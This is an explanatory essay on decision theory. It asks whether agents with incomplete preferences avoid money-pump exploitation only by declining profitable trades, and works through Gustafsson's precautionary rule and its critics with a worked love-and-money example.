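# Do agents with incomplete preferences avoid exploitation only by refusing profitable trades?

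## Preference gaps, chains of trades and the charge against looking ahead

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Someone torn between careers in accounting and music may be in that position. Standard theories of rational choice rule this out by assuming completeness, the principle that for any two options an agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.

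One can defend a principle of this kind with a money-pump argument. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent could accept, knowing the whole series in advance, and that would leave it paying for something it could have kept for free. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955. In it, a job candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, and a dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the candidate holds the original contract and has lost $60.

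An agent with incomplete preferences need not trade in circles like this. But it still seems vulnerable to a similar loss, because it has no preference against certain trades, and a chain of them can leave it with something worse than it started with. The obvious reply is to have the agent look ahead and refuse the first trade. Critics answer that refusing only replaces a loss with a missed opportunity.

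The dispute matters to both decision theory and AI safety. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the axioms of expected utility theory, on which a rational agent ranks uncertain prospects by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. Completeness is his first axiom, and his arguments for the others (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume it. In AI safety, Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences so that people can still shut them down.

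### What a preference gap is

The definitions rest on a single relation. Write X ≿ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y". Then:

- The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) if X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- It is indifferent between X and Y (X ~ Y) if both hold.
- It has a preference gap between X and Y (X ∥ Y) if neither holds.

Completeness requires that at least one of X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X holds for every pair of options X and Y, so it rules out only preference gaps.

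An agent offered two options will choose one whether it is indifferent between them or has a preference gap, so its choice is not evidence for either. The usual defence of completeness, as *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports it, is that "people, in the end, make choices", but an agent with incomplete preferences makes choices too. Savage, Aumann, Bewley and Mandler all argued against completeness as a requirement of rationality.

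But if gaps and indifference lead to the same conduct, they differ only in name. Gustafsson points out that if an agent satisfies expected utility theory, replacing all its indifferences with gaps does not make it more exploitable. Completeness matters in practice only if a gap can lead an agent to act differently than indifference would.

The souring test distinguishes indifference from a preference gap. A souring of an option is a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A sweetening is certainly better in one such respect and otherwise the same. Either change turns indifference into a preference, so someone indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will prefer whichever one comes with an extra cent. A preference gap can survive such a change. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Kay finds neither a six-day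 beach holiday with her children nor a two-month oil-painting course better than the other. A seventh day would improve the holiday but still not make it better for her than the course, as it would have if the original two had been equally good.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Savage hinted at the test in 1954, Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Joseph Raz later applied it to the value of two careers, as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) treats insensitivity to small improvements and worsenings as a defining feature of incomparability.

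Philosophers disagree about what the test shows. Some think one option is better than, worse than or equal to the other, and that people like Kay don't know which. Others attribute the result to vagueness in the word "better". Ruth Chang holds that the options are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". These are disputes about value, and whichever view is right, the problem with trades arises if an agent's preferences have the right structure. People often do treat very different options this way, if only because working out a common measure would be too taxing.

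Gustafsson builds the test into his account in two steps. He first stipulates that a gap between two options must remain after some souring of at least one of them. If every souring of either option would settle the preference, he counts the agent as indifferent. He then makes a substantive assumption about rationality, that if a gap between X and Y remains after a small worsening of X, it should also remain after some small worsening of Y.

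### An agent with two weighings

Suppose, for example, that an agent cares about two goods, love and money, and each option is a pair (love, money). The agent has no exact exchange rate between the two goods, but it accepts two weighings. The first gives love a weight of 0.4 and money a weight of 0.6, and the second reverses them. An option's score under a weighing is the weighted sum of its two goods.

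The agent prefers X to Y when X scores at least as high as Y under both weighings and higher under at least one. It has a preference gap between them when X scores higher under one weighing and Y scores higher under the other. It is indifferent only when X and Y have equal scores under each weighing.

Let A be the career in accounting, with no love and ten units of money, and let B be the career in music, with ten units of love and no money. Under the first weighing A scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, and under the second it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The sweetened and soured versions are scored the same way.

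| Option | (Love, money) | First weighing (love 0.4, money 0.6) | Second weighing (love 0.6, money 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | (0, 11) | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| A | (0, 10) | 6 | 4 |
| A− | (0, 9) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| A−− | (0, 8) | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| B | (10, 0) | 4 | 6 |
| B− | (9, 0) | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Both weighings rank the accounting options A+, A, A−, A−− from best to worst, and both rank B above B−, so there are no gaps within either career. Under the first weighing, even the worst accounting option, A−−, scores 4.8, more than the 4 scored by the best music option, B. Under the second, even the worst music option, B−, scores 5.4, more than the 4.4 scored by the best accounting option, A+. So each of the four accounting options has a gap with each of the two music options.

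The gaps are wide but limited. Suppose B is fixed and the accountant's money, m, varies. Accounting ranks higher under the first weighing when 0.6m is greater than 4, and B ranks higher under the second when 0.4m is less than 6, so the gap lasts while m is strictly between about 6.7 and 15. The agent prefers accounting if it pays 15 units and music if accounting pays only 6. Gustafsson's symmetry assumption also holds in this model without being stipulated, because in a gap each option is strictly better under one of the weighings, and a small enough worsening of either option leaves it ahead under that weighing.

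No utility scale can represent such preferences by giving options the same utility whenever the agent has no preference between them. A and B would get the same number, and so would B and A−, so A and A− would too, although the agent prefers A. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, show the same thing with pizza. Two people who must agree on a topping have no joint preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

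### How a chain of trades can end in a loss

Decision theorists represent problems of this kind as trees. A tree has points where the agent chooses, a branch for each option, and an outcome at the end of every path. In the trees relevant here, the agent chooses at each point whether to accept or refuse a trade.

Two conditions make the trees a fair test. The agent's preferences stay the same throughout, so a bad result cannot come from a change of mind. The agent also knows the whole tree before its first choice. Gustafsson requires this because losing to someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality.

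The basic case for preference gaps is the single-souring tree, which Gustafsson traces to Ruth Chang. The agent starts with A and faces at most two choices:

1. Keep A, which ends the matter, or trade A for B and go on.
2. Keep B, or trade B for A−. Either way the matter ends.

There are three possible results: A, B and A−. Only one comparison among them is settled, which is that A is better than A−.

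An agent that chooses myopically, in Gustafsson's term, treats each trade as if it were the last one it would ever make. Suppose such an agent holds A and is offered B. It has a preference gap between the two, so accepting would not go against any of its preferences, and it accepts. It is then offered A− in exchange for B. There is a gap here as well (4 against 5.4 under the first weighing, 6 against 3.6 under the second), so again it may accept. If it does, it ends with the accounting career at nine units of money, which is worse under both weighings than the same career at ten, which it could have kept by refusing both trades.

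John Broome illustrates the same structure with the story of Abraham and Isaac, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. God commands Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. If obeying God and saving Isaac are values too different for any determinate weighing, Abraham can defensibly set out, and at the foot of the mountain he can defensibly turn back. But turning back there is definitely worse than never having left home, because the trust between father and son has already suffered. Refusing to set out is A, the sacrifice is B, and turning back at the mountain is A−.

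A loss of one unit of money is small, but it can grow with more offers. Suppose the agent in the numerical model keeps accepting trades across gaps, and each time it returns to a career, the version it gets is one unit worse than the one it last held. It goes from (0, 10) to (10, 0), then to (0, 9), (9, 0), (0, 8), (8, 0) and so on. Every trade crosses a gap until the agent reaches (3, 0). It then refuses (0, 2), which ties with (3, 0) under the first weighing and scores lower under the second. By then it has traded an option that scored 6 and 4 under the two weighings for one that scores 1.2 and 1.8.

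The job candidate with cyclic preferences strictly prefers each new contract to the one in hand, so a candidate who considers the offers one at a time accepts them all. In the single-souring tree, the agent's preferences permit the trades but never compel them. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and concedes that it makes a poor scheme for a swindler, who may end up having only exchanged B for A. He objects that an agent can go through the whole sequence and end up with less than it could have kept, without ever doing anything its preferences forbid.

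A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices by reasoning backwards from the end of the decision tree. Before the first trade, it sees that it might take either B or A− at the second choice. On Gustafsson's argument, it should then decline the first trade, because accepting could leave it with something worse than A but not with anything it prefers to A.

### The charge

Looking ahead therefore prevents the loss, but critics suspect that an agent that keeps A avoids it by passing something up. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal defence of agents with preference gaps, helps to clarify this dispute by separating two standards. An agent is "unexploitable" if its own preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is "opportunistic" if it never accepts a sure loss at all and never passes up a sure gain.

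Wentworth and Lorell argue for a strong version of that suspicion in *Why Not Subagents?*. They argue that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own preferences than another available to it. Their argument covers more than the single-souring tree and relies on commitments the agent could make in advance. But the complaint against looking ahead can also be made without their argument, as three claims.

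1. **The agent declines a trade it would otherwise accept.** If B for A were the only offer, the agent could take it without going against any preference. What changes its conduct is the later offer of A−, which it would be free to refuse. It seems odd that an extra option of that sort should put a perfectly acceptable trade out of bounds. "Would otherwise accept" is a little strong, since a gap leaves the agent as free to keep A as to trade it. But if the agent does sometimes trade when B is the end of the matter, and never does when A− might follow, then its foresight has cost it some trades.

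2. **The trade was worth something to the agent.** B contains ten units of love and A contains none. Under the second weighing, which the agent itself regards as acceptable, moving from A to B raises the score from 4 to 6. Under the first weighing the same move lowers it from 6 to 4, so nobody can say that the agent simply values B more. The critic needs only the weaker thought that the chance of B had some value by the agent's own lights, and that a policy of always declining throws the chance away.

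3. **Declining is the agent's only protection.** The danger lies at the second choice, where the agent has no preference that would hold it to B. If it cannot count on itself to refuse A− there, the only safe course is never to arrive. An agent with complete preferences has no such difficulty. One that used only the second weighing would trade A for B and then keep B, because 6 is more than 3.6. One that used only the first would keep A, because 6 is more than 4 and more than 5.4. Each gets the outcome it ranks highest and neither has to be careful. The agent with the gap, on this view, can only be safe by staying with A, even on the days when it would have been glad to have B.

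## Why an agent that looks ahead declines the first trade

The agent has a preferential gap between A and B, so its preferences allow it either to keep A or to trade it away. The charge therefore needs a further argument for its assumption that an agent with foresight will decline the first trade, and Gustafsson gives a detailed one.

The sophisticated agent reasons back from the end of the tree, a method called backward induction. It relies on separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get, not on options it has already turned down.

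The method is straightforward to apply when the agent prefers one option at every choice. Suppose the job candidate, who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, starts with A. The dean offers C for A, then B for C, and finally A− for B, where A− is contract A minus a small payment. A candidate who looks ahead knows they would accept the final offer, because they prefer A− to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with A−, so they would refuse it and keep C, which they prefer. The first offer is then a choice between C and A, so they accept it and end up with C without paying anything.

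An agent with foresight in this sense still decides one step at a time. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, contrasts this with a "unified" approach, in which the agent chooses a whole path through the tree at the start. A unified agent in the single-souring tree would compare A, B and A− together and would never choose A−. But an agent's self-control may not extend far enough into the future for that. Rabinowicz concludes that the advice drawn from money-pump arguments applies only to agents that make their decisions separately.

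### Where backward induction runs out

At the second choice in the single-souring tree, the agent has a gap between B and A−, so neither option is irrational. Gustafsson avoids calling them "permitted", because he thinks an option on one side of a gap is neither permitted nor prohibited, but the argument here doesn't depend on that. The agent will choose one, even if arbitrarily, but it can't predict which from its preferences.

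When the agent reasons back to the first choice, it must therefore compare keeping A with a trade that could lead to either B or A−. If it knew it would end up with B, it could either trade or keep A, but if it knew it would end up with A−, it should keep A. Ordinary backward induction replaces each later choice with its result, but here the later choice has no single result. The agent needs a rule for comparing an outcome it can have now with a set of outcomes it will later choose from.

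A lenient rule would allow the trade whenever it could lead to an outcome no worse than A, such as B. But an agent following this rule could make the trade, then take A−, and end up worse off without making any irrational choice. Martin Peterson argued in 2007 that accepting the first trade must be permissible. Gustafsson replies that this argument tacitly assumes the agent is myopic.

### Forcing a loss and merely permitting one

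The single-souring tree is a non-forcing pump in Gustafsson's sense, meaning that it is never irrational for the agent to go along with it, but rationality does not require this at every step. A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step.

The job candidate's preferences leave them open to a forcing pump even if they look ahead. Suppose the candidate holds A and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the candidate accepts one: first A− for A, then B for A, then C for A. At the last offer, the candidate would take C, which they prefer to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A− and B, and they take A−. They have paid for a contract they could have kept by refusing all three offers. They did what their strict preferences required at every step, so it is natural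 to blame the preferences.

In the single-souring tree, by contrast, an agent can avoid the loss by refusing at either point, as *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on whether money-pump arguments apply to advanced AI, points out. An agent that loses here could have avoided the loss without changing its preferences. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* notes that this makes it tempting to regard the losing agent as less rational than a more careful agent with the same preferences, since nothing forced it to choose as it did.

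If that is right, an agent with gaps in its preferences needs a rule of conduct as well. Gustafsson argues for such a rule, although he doesn't mean it as a defence of gaps. He then constructs a longer tree, the precaution tree, in which following the rule leads to a loss.

### The argument that the first trade is irrational

Gustafsson's argument has four premises:

1. **Separability.** Only the options still open bear on whether a choice is rational.
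2. **The losing sequence is irrational.** If the agent knows the whole tree and prefers A to its souring A−, then it is irrational to trade A for B and afterwards take A−.
3. **An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice.** This holds provided the agent's beliefs and preferences are not themselves irrational.
4. **Later choices don't change the status of earlier ones.** Whether a choice is rational may depend on what the agent believes it will do later, but not on what it in fact does.

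If an agent makes both trades and ends with A−, its sequence of choices is irrational by the second premise. If its beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the swap of B for A−, because by then A is no longer available, the agent has no preference between B and A−, and separability rules out counting A against either of them. So the irrational choice was trading A for B.

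An agent that makes the first trade and then keeps B hasn't lost anything it prefers to B. But if it had taken A− instead, its first trade would have been irrational, by the reasoning just given. Its beliefs and preferences up to that point would have been the same, so the two cases differ only in what the agent did later. By the fourth premise, that difference can't affect whether the first trade was rational, so the trade was irrational even though the agent kept B. An agent that wants to avoid irrational choices therefore keeps A.

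The argument needs all four premises. Without separability, one could allow the first trade and say that only the second is irrational. Gustafsson considers a version of this in which the agent, having made the first trade, assumes that its choice was rational. Since that trade would have been a mistake if it led to A−, the agent infers that it must now keep B. He objects that A is a sunk cost by then. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a half-built canal. Whether to finish it should not depend on whether you dug the first half yourself or found it there.

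Without the fourth premise, the first trade would be irrational only for agents that go on to take A−. Gustafsson held this view in 2016, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, but had rejected it by 2022 because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on events that haven't happened yet. We judge a driver who overtakes on a blind bend much the same whether or not a car was coming. The comparison is imperfect because the driver doesn't control whether a car comes, whereas the agent will itself choose between B and A−.

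Gustafsson also supports his verdict by asking which choice the agent would regret. Suppose an accountant leaves for a career in music and later returns to accounting at nine units of money instead of ten. If she regrets either choice, it should be leaving, because she gave up the same job at better pay, which she prefers to what she has now. She has no reason to regret returning, because she doesn't prefer the music career to her current job. She knows this in advance, so the prospect of regret can't protect her at the second choice, and any caution has to come at the first.

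### The precautionary rule

The derivation leads to a principle that Gustafsson calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent knows that it can either take X now or choose later between Y and X−, a souring of X. If it prefers X to X− and does not prefer Y to X−, it takes X now.

The agent has reason to decline the first trade only if it does not prefer Y to X−. In the numerical model, if the last offer is accounting at nine units of money, the agent has a preferential gap between that and B, so it must decline the first trade. If the last offer is accounting at only six units, the agent prefers B and can safely make the first trade, because it knows it will refuse the last one. The only dangerous final offers are those below ten units but above about 6.7, where the gap with B begins.

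Minimal Unidimensional Precaution covers only trees of this shape. The more general precautionary rule starts from the outcomes an option might lead to if the agent makes no irrational choices afterwards. Call these its allowed outcomes. It is irrational to choose X over Y if both of the following hold:

- some allowed outcome of X is less preferred than some allowed outcome of Y;
- no allowed outcome of Y is less preferred than any allowed outcome of X.

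In the single-souring tree, the allowed outcomes of trading are B and A−, and the only allowed outcome of keeping is A. The agent prefers A to A−, so trading meets the first condition. It prefers neither B nor A− to A, so trading also meets the second condition and is therefore irrational. For the same reason, keeping A is not irrational. When each option has just one allowed outcome, the rule reduces to the familiar principle of not choosing an option when you prefer the alternative.

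Gustafsson defends the general rule more simply, by arguing that trading has a possible downside and no possible upside. He describes this defence as slightly less conclusive than his derivation of the narrower principle. Its weak point is that it counts an outcome as an upside only if the agent strictly prefers it to A, which excludes B even though one of the agent's own weighings ranks B higher. Whether the agent loses anything of value by passing up B is a separate question from whether the rule is sound.

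It also leaves out how likely each outcome is. Suppose the agent thinks it will keep B with probability q and take A− otherwise, and scores this gamble by the average amounts of love and money it would bring. The trade then scores 5.4 − 1.4q under the first weighing and 3.6 + 2.4q under the second, while keeping A scores 6 and 4. A always scores higher under the first weighing, but the trade scores higher under the second whenever q is more than one in six. The agent therefore prefers A to the gamble only if q is at most one in six. If it would settle the second choice by tossing a coin, the trade scores 4.7 and 4.8, and the agent has a gap between the gamble and A.

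If the agent treats its later choice as a gamble, its preferences usually leave it free to trade. The precautionary rule still forbids the trade, however close q is to one. Gustafsson can accept both points without contradiction, because his derivation never treats the later choice as a gamble. The case for caution therefore rests on the premises about sequences of choices, not on the agent's attitude to risk.

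### An agent that is sure it would keep B

The case against the rule is clearest when q equals one. Suppose the agent settles every choice across a gap by the same habit and knows that this habit will lead it to keep B. Trading A for B then seems no more dangerous than it would be if the agent could never get A−, so the agent seems to have no reason to decline the trade.

Gustafsson replies that his derivation makes no assumptions about what the agent believes it will do, so the premises are just as plausible when the agent is certain what it will do. He suspects that the objection seems appealing because of a different idea, that an agent with a settled habit would be irrational to break it. That idea would make swapping B for A− irrational, and the derivation would fail. But it conflicts with separability, because the habit doesn't make A− any worse than B.

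This reply doesn't quite meet the objection, which requires only that the agent won't break the habit, not that breaking it would be irrational. Separability limits what rationality can require at the second choice, and leaves the agent free to choose either option when it prefers neither. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, which defends a version of separability, accepts that an agent may use options it turned down earlier to break a deadlock, but denies that rationality can require this. An agent that happens to keep B every time therefore breaks no rule at the second choice, and it can know at the first choice that it will keep B.

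Gustafsson is right that the derivation goes through regardless. But if it implies that an agent with well-founded certainty about its own conduct must still guard against that conduct, perhaps one of the premises is too strong. The most likely candidate is the premise that the losing sequence is irrational, because it applies to anyone who knows the decision tree, whatever they have good reason to believe about themselves. Suppose the confident agent takes A−, to its own surprise. It has lost something, but it acted on a reasonable prediction that turned out to be false. Gustafsson excuses an agent that loses because someone else knew more about the offers to come. An agent that misjudges itself has a weaker excuse, since the surprise was its own doing, but it may still have one.

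A bolder version of the objection relies on the agent's control over its second choice instead of a prediction about it. The agent can trade A for B and then choose to keep B. *There are no coherence theorems* recommends a policy like this: "if I go up at node 1, I will go down at node 2", where going up means accepting a trade. Following the policy never requires the agent to act against a strict preference.

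If separability is true, having adopted the policy gives the agent no reason to refuse A− once it holds B, and a sophisticated agent will foresee this. The policy can then serve only as a habit that the agent expects to follow, which is the case of certainty again. The policy can give the agent a reason to refuse A− only if an earlier plan can properly settle a later choice, in which case separability is false or needs qualification. Either way, an agent can rely on "just choose well later" only if it has grounds to expect that it will choose well.

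### Can reasonable choices add up to an irrational sequence?

Rabinowicz challenged the premise that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice. In his 2012 counterexample, he models an agent with preference gaps as undecided between two complete rankings. The first puts B above A and A above A−. The second puts A above A− and A− above B. Trading A for B is reasonable because the first ranking favours it, and trading B for A− is reasonable because the second does. But the two trades together are irrational because both rankings put A above A−.

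The agent that weighs love against money fits this description. Each trade is an improvement under one of its weighings, but the two trades together leave it worse off under both.

Gustafsson objects that the example as it stands depends on myopic choice. The agent approves the first trade by comparing A with B, as though it would stop at B. In correspondence with him, Rabinowicz suggested changing the example so that the agent is highly but mistakenly confident that it would keep B. The agent then looks ahead, makes the first trade because it expects to keep B, and still ends up with A−.

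Gustafsson argues against the repaired version that an agent makes one choice at a time and never chooses a whole sequence at once. If neither choice was irrational, the agent never ought to have chosen differently, so calling the sequence irrational gives it no guidance. If the requirement instead applies at the last step, when the agent is about to complete the sequence, then that step is irrational and the premise still stands.

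*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* reaches the same conclusion by asking what an agent should do, all things considered, when the verdict on a single choice conflicts with the verdict on the sequence. If there is no answer, rationality splits into a great many separate assessments, because every choice completes countless sequences, including one that goes back to the agent's first ever choice. If the agent should always follow the verdict on the single choice, the verdict on the sequence never affects what it should do. If the agent should sometimes follow the verdict on the sequence, what it should choose now depends on something other than the available options, which separability forbids.

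These arguments make a good case for the premise, but they don't show that the losing sequence is irrational. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues that it isn't. The paper considers an agent that turned down A+ for B and can now swap B for A, and another that turned down B+ for A and can now swap A for B. Either agent would end up with something worse than what it turned down if it swapped. If swapping were therefore less rational than staying put, B would be the more rational choice for the first agent and A for the second, although both are choosing between A and B. Separability rules that out, so the paper concludes that swapping is no less rational than staying put.

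Gustafsson can place the fault in the first choice instead, but only where the agent had a safe alternative. Suppose that taking A leads to an offer of B−, and taking B leads to an offer of A−. The precautionary rule excludes neither choice, since each branch could end in something worse than what the other branch offers. If the losing sequences are irrational in this tree too, the same reasoning leaves the agent with no rational first choice. Gustafsson could accept that, since he thinks the preferences are irrational anyway, but it gives a defender of gaps a reason to doubt that the losing sequences are irrational.

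The paper's positive argument compares one agent at two times with two parents who choose on behalf of their child and want the same things for her. Each parent makes one choice. Neither choice is worse than its alternative given what the other parent does, but the child may still end up with less than she could have had. The paper holds that neither parent has been irrational, and that a single agent who makes both choices hasn't been either.

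The comparison is less persuasive for the single-souring tree, where the first parent can give the child A. Letting the second parent decide could leave her with A−, and could not get her anything that either parent prefers to A. That looks harmless if the first parent knows that the second will choose B, but careless if the first parent has no idea what the second will do, even if we never judge the two choices as a sequence.

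## What the agent gives up by declining

An agent that follows the precautionary rule in the single-souring tree keeps A, and critics say it stays safe by passing up an opportunity. One can test this claim by using the agent's own preferences to compare A with every other outcome it could have reached.

If the agent prefers something it could certainly have reached to what it has, it has passed up a sure gain. If it has a preferential gap between the two, the alternative would be a gain on one weighing and a loss on the other, and the agent has no way to combine these into a single figure. A critic who supplied a way to do so would be judging the agent by somebody else's preferences. Even a weight of 0.5 on each good wouldn't show a loss, since A and B would both score 5.

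### Being free to trade and wanting to trade

In the single-souring tree, an agent that keeps A could have ended up with A−, which it likes less, or B, which it doesn't prefer to A. So it hasn't passed up a sure gain.

The critic can answer, correctly, that the agent would have been free to take B if A− had not been on offer, but this doesn't show that the agent wanted B. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* borrows Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they make mandatory and the choices the agent actually makes. The agent's preferences permit swapping A for B but never make it mandatory.

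The agent is also free to make many trades that it couldn't plausibly want to make. Since the gap with B extends down to about 6.7 units of money, an agent holding B may swap it for an accounting career that pays that little, and an agent holding A may swap it for a music career with only 6.7 units of love. If being free to make a trade showed that the agent wanted to make it, this agent would want to leave accounting for music at a discount of a third, and then want to return to accounting at the same discount.

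The agent would also give something up if it only had to choose between A and B. Taking A would leave it two points worse off under the second weighing than taking B, and taking B would leave it two points worse off under the first. Anyone who chooses across a gap takes a loss of this kind, and the later offer of A− doesn't make it any larger.

The later offer does change how often the agent ends up with B. Suppose that in plain choices it takes B in a fraction r of cases. Its careers then average 10r units of love and 10(1 − r) of money, which scores 6 − 2r under the first weighing and 4 + 2r under the second. If it always keeps A, it scores 6 and 4. For any r above zero, the old habit scores lower under the first weighing and higher under the second, so the agent has a gap between the two habits as well. The critic was right that caution gives up the chance of B, but the agent doesn't prefer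 that chance to the certainty of A.

Some people would mind never having a musical career, or would value keeping the possibility open. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about, so the outcomes should include these concerns and the scores should reflect them from the start. The agent may then have no preferential gap between A and B, and the tree may no longer be a single-souring tree.

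Caution makes the outcome depend on where the agent starts. An agent that starts with B and is offered A, then B−, keeps B by the same reasoning. Two agents with identical preferences can therefore end up in different careers because they began in different ones, though neither prefers the other's career to its own.

### A rule that refuses too much

A simpler way to avoid exploitation is to trade only for what you strictly prefer. Wentworth suggested this in *Why Subagents?*, written before his work with Lorell. The essay describes an agent that has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom pizza, and interprets this to mean that the agent would rather keep whichever it has. This agent won't swap in either direction, whereas an indifferent agent would be willing to swap back and forth as long as swapping was free.

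The essay models such an agent as a committee in which every member has a utility function and can veto any trade. In its example, one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Both will trade a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both, but one of them will always veto a swap of one topping for the other. Wentworth argues that a large enough committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided they contain no cycles.

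The agent that weighs love against money can be modeled as a committee of two, with one member for each weighing. In the single-souring tree, trading A for B lowers the score from 6 to 4 on the first weighing, so the member who uses that weighing vetoes the trade. The agent keeps A and is no worse off. It avoids harm in every tree, because an agent that accepts only trades that leave no member worse off can't end up worse off than it started.

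In the single-sweetening tree, the agent can keep A, or trade it for B and then choose between B and A+, the accounting career with eleven units of money. The same member vetoes the same trade, so the agent keeps A and never reaches the second choice. Both members would have voted to swap A directly for A+, which scores 6.6 and 4.4 against 6 and 4 for A. The critics are right that this agent passes up a sure gain.

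This failure requires both the gap between A and B and a committee that votes on each trade as if it were the last. If the members voted on the whole plan of trading A for B and then B for A+, they would approve it unanimously. *Why Subagents?* says its committee doesn't throw away resources, but that is true only if the agent can reach every improvement without a step that some member would veto. Wentworth and Lorell's later pizza example has the same structure as the single-sweetening tree, since the agent has to go through anchovy to get from mushroom to pepperoni.

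An agent that follows the precautionary rule does better. At the second choice it has a gap between B and A+, so trading could end with either. The agent prefers A+ to A and doesn't prefer A to B. Trading could therefore bring a gain and couldn't bring a loss, so the rule forbids keeping A and the agent trades. It may then take A+, which is a gain, or stay with B. If it stays with B, it scores 4 and 6 instead of 6.6 and 4.4. Because it has a gap between those two outcomes, it hasn't passed up a sure gain.

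The single-souring and single-sweetening trees begin with the same offer of B for A. The rule forbids that trade in one tree and requires it in the other because the last offer differs by two units of money, so the rule doesn't make the agent generally reluctant to trade.

An agent that keeps A ends up with something it likes less than A+, which it could certainly have if it chose to. The rule forbids the agent to keep A even if it thinks there is a probability q that it will stay with B after trading. One might object that the rule is now too strict. Treated as a gamble, the trade scores 6.6 − 2.6q and 4.4 + 1.6q, so the agent prefers it to A only if q is no more than about 0.23. Above that, the agent has a gap between the gamble and A. But the agent itself decides whether it stays with B, so q is not a risk that the world imposes on it.

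### What a later gap can do to a profitable trade

In both of these trees, the first trade is between options separated by a preferential gap. One might worry more that an agent with gaps must sometimes refuse an offer it strictly prefers, if it can't rely on its later choices to preserve the gain.

This can't happen with one later choice, as long as the agent's preferences are transitive and it knows what the offers will be. Suppose it holds A and can trade it for C, which it prefers. It can then keep C or swap it for D. It won't swap if it prefers C to D. Since it prefers C to A, transitivity means that if it preferred A to D, it would also prefer C to D and keep C. So the agent will swap only if it doesn't prefer A to D.

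The same argument applies if the second choice has a hundred options, because any option the agent might take must pass the same comparison with C. Trading A for C therefore has an upside and no downside, so the precautionary rule requires it.

An agent that profits from one trade may lose the profit in the next. Suppose it trades A, with scores of 6 and 4, for A+, with scores of 6.6 and 4.4, and then trades A+ for B, with scores of 4 and 6. The first trade is an improvement, and the second is between options it has no preference between. It ends up with B, which it neither prefers to A nor considers worse.

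Both assumptions matter. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* mostly assumes strong acyclicity, which is weaker than transitivity and excludes any cycle of "at least as preferred" comparisons that contains a strict preference. An agent can satisfy strong acyclicity while preferring C to A and A to D and having a gap between C and D. Starting with A, it could trade up to C and then swap C for D, which it likes less than A. The love-and-money model doesn't allow this, because if X scores at least as high as Y under both weighings, and Y at least as high as Z, then X scores at least as high as Z under both.

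The result can also fail under uncertainty. Suppose the agent has a mixed job with five units of love and five of money, which scores 5 under both weighings. It can trade this job for a coin toss between accounting with eleven units of money and music with eleven units of love. The toss averages 5.5 units of each good and scores 5.5 under both weighings, so the agent prefers it. After the toss, the agent can switch from accounting to music with eight units of love, or from music to accounting with eight units of money. Each switch crosses a gap. An agent that would switch in either case averages four units of each good and scores 4 under both weighings, so its plan is worse than keeping the mixed job, even though it makes at most one sideways move whichever way the coin lands.

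Even when everything is certain, two later gaps are enough to undo a gain. Suppose the agent holds A and faces up to three offers, and the matter ends as soon as it refuses one:

1. A+ for A.
2. B for A+.
3. A− for B.

The first trade is strictly profitable, and the next two are each between options that the agent's preferences don't rank. An agent that takes every trade its preferences permit can go from accounting with ten units of money to accounting with eleven, then to music, then back to accounting with nine.

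The last two offers form a single-souring tree that starts from A+, so the precautionary agent will refuse to trade A+ for B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A and A+. The agent accepts it and keeps the extra unit of money.

The precautionary agent accepts the first offer because it predicts that it will be cautious at the second, which makes the first safe. An agent that used its foresight more crudely might see that the chain can end in A− and refuse to start, giving up a sure gain.

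The table compares what different agents pass up in these trees. The last two columns show how much the score would have changed if the agent had ended with the outcome it passed up.

| Tree and agent | Ends with | Passes up | First weighing | Second weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring, precautionary | A | B | −2 | +2 |
| Single-sweetening, trades only for what it strictly prefers | A | A+ | +0.6 | +0.4 |
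| Single-sweetening, precautionary, stays with B | B | A+ | +2.6 | −1.6 |
| Three-offer chain, precautionary | A+ | B | −2.6 | +1.6 |

Only the agent that trades solely for what it strictly prefers has passed up an option that is better under both weighings. The precautionary agent gives up more under one weighing, but always gets something in return under the other.

This follows partly from how the rule works. If trading A away could lead, through choices that aren't irrational, to an outcome the agent prefers to A, the rule allows the trade. So when the rule makes an agent keep A, the agent gives up no such outcome.

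That leaves two ways for a cautious agent to miss a gain. Its caution at later choices can rule out a good outcome that was physically within reach, as in Gustafsson's precaution tree. The rule also sometimes permits both options, so the agent may decline even though it doesn't have to.

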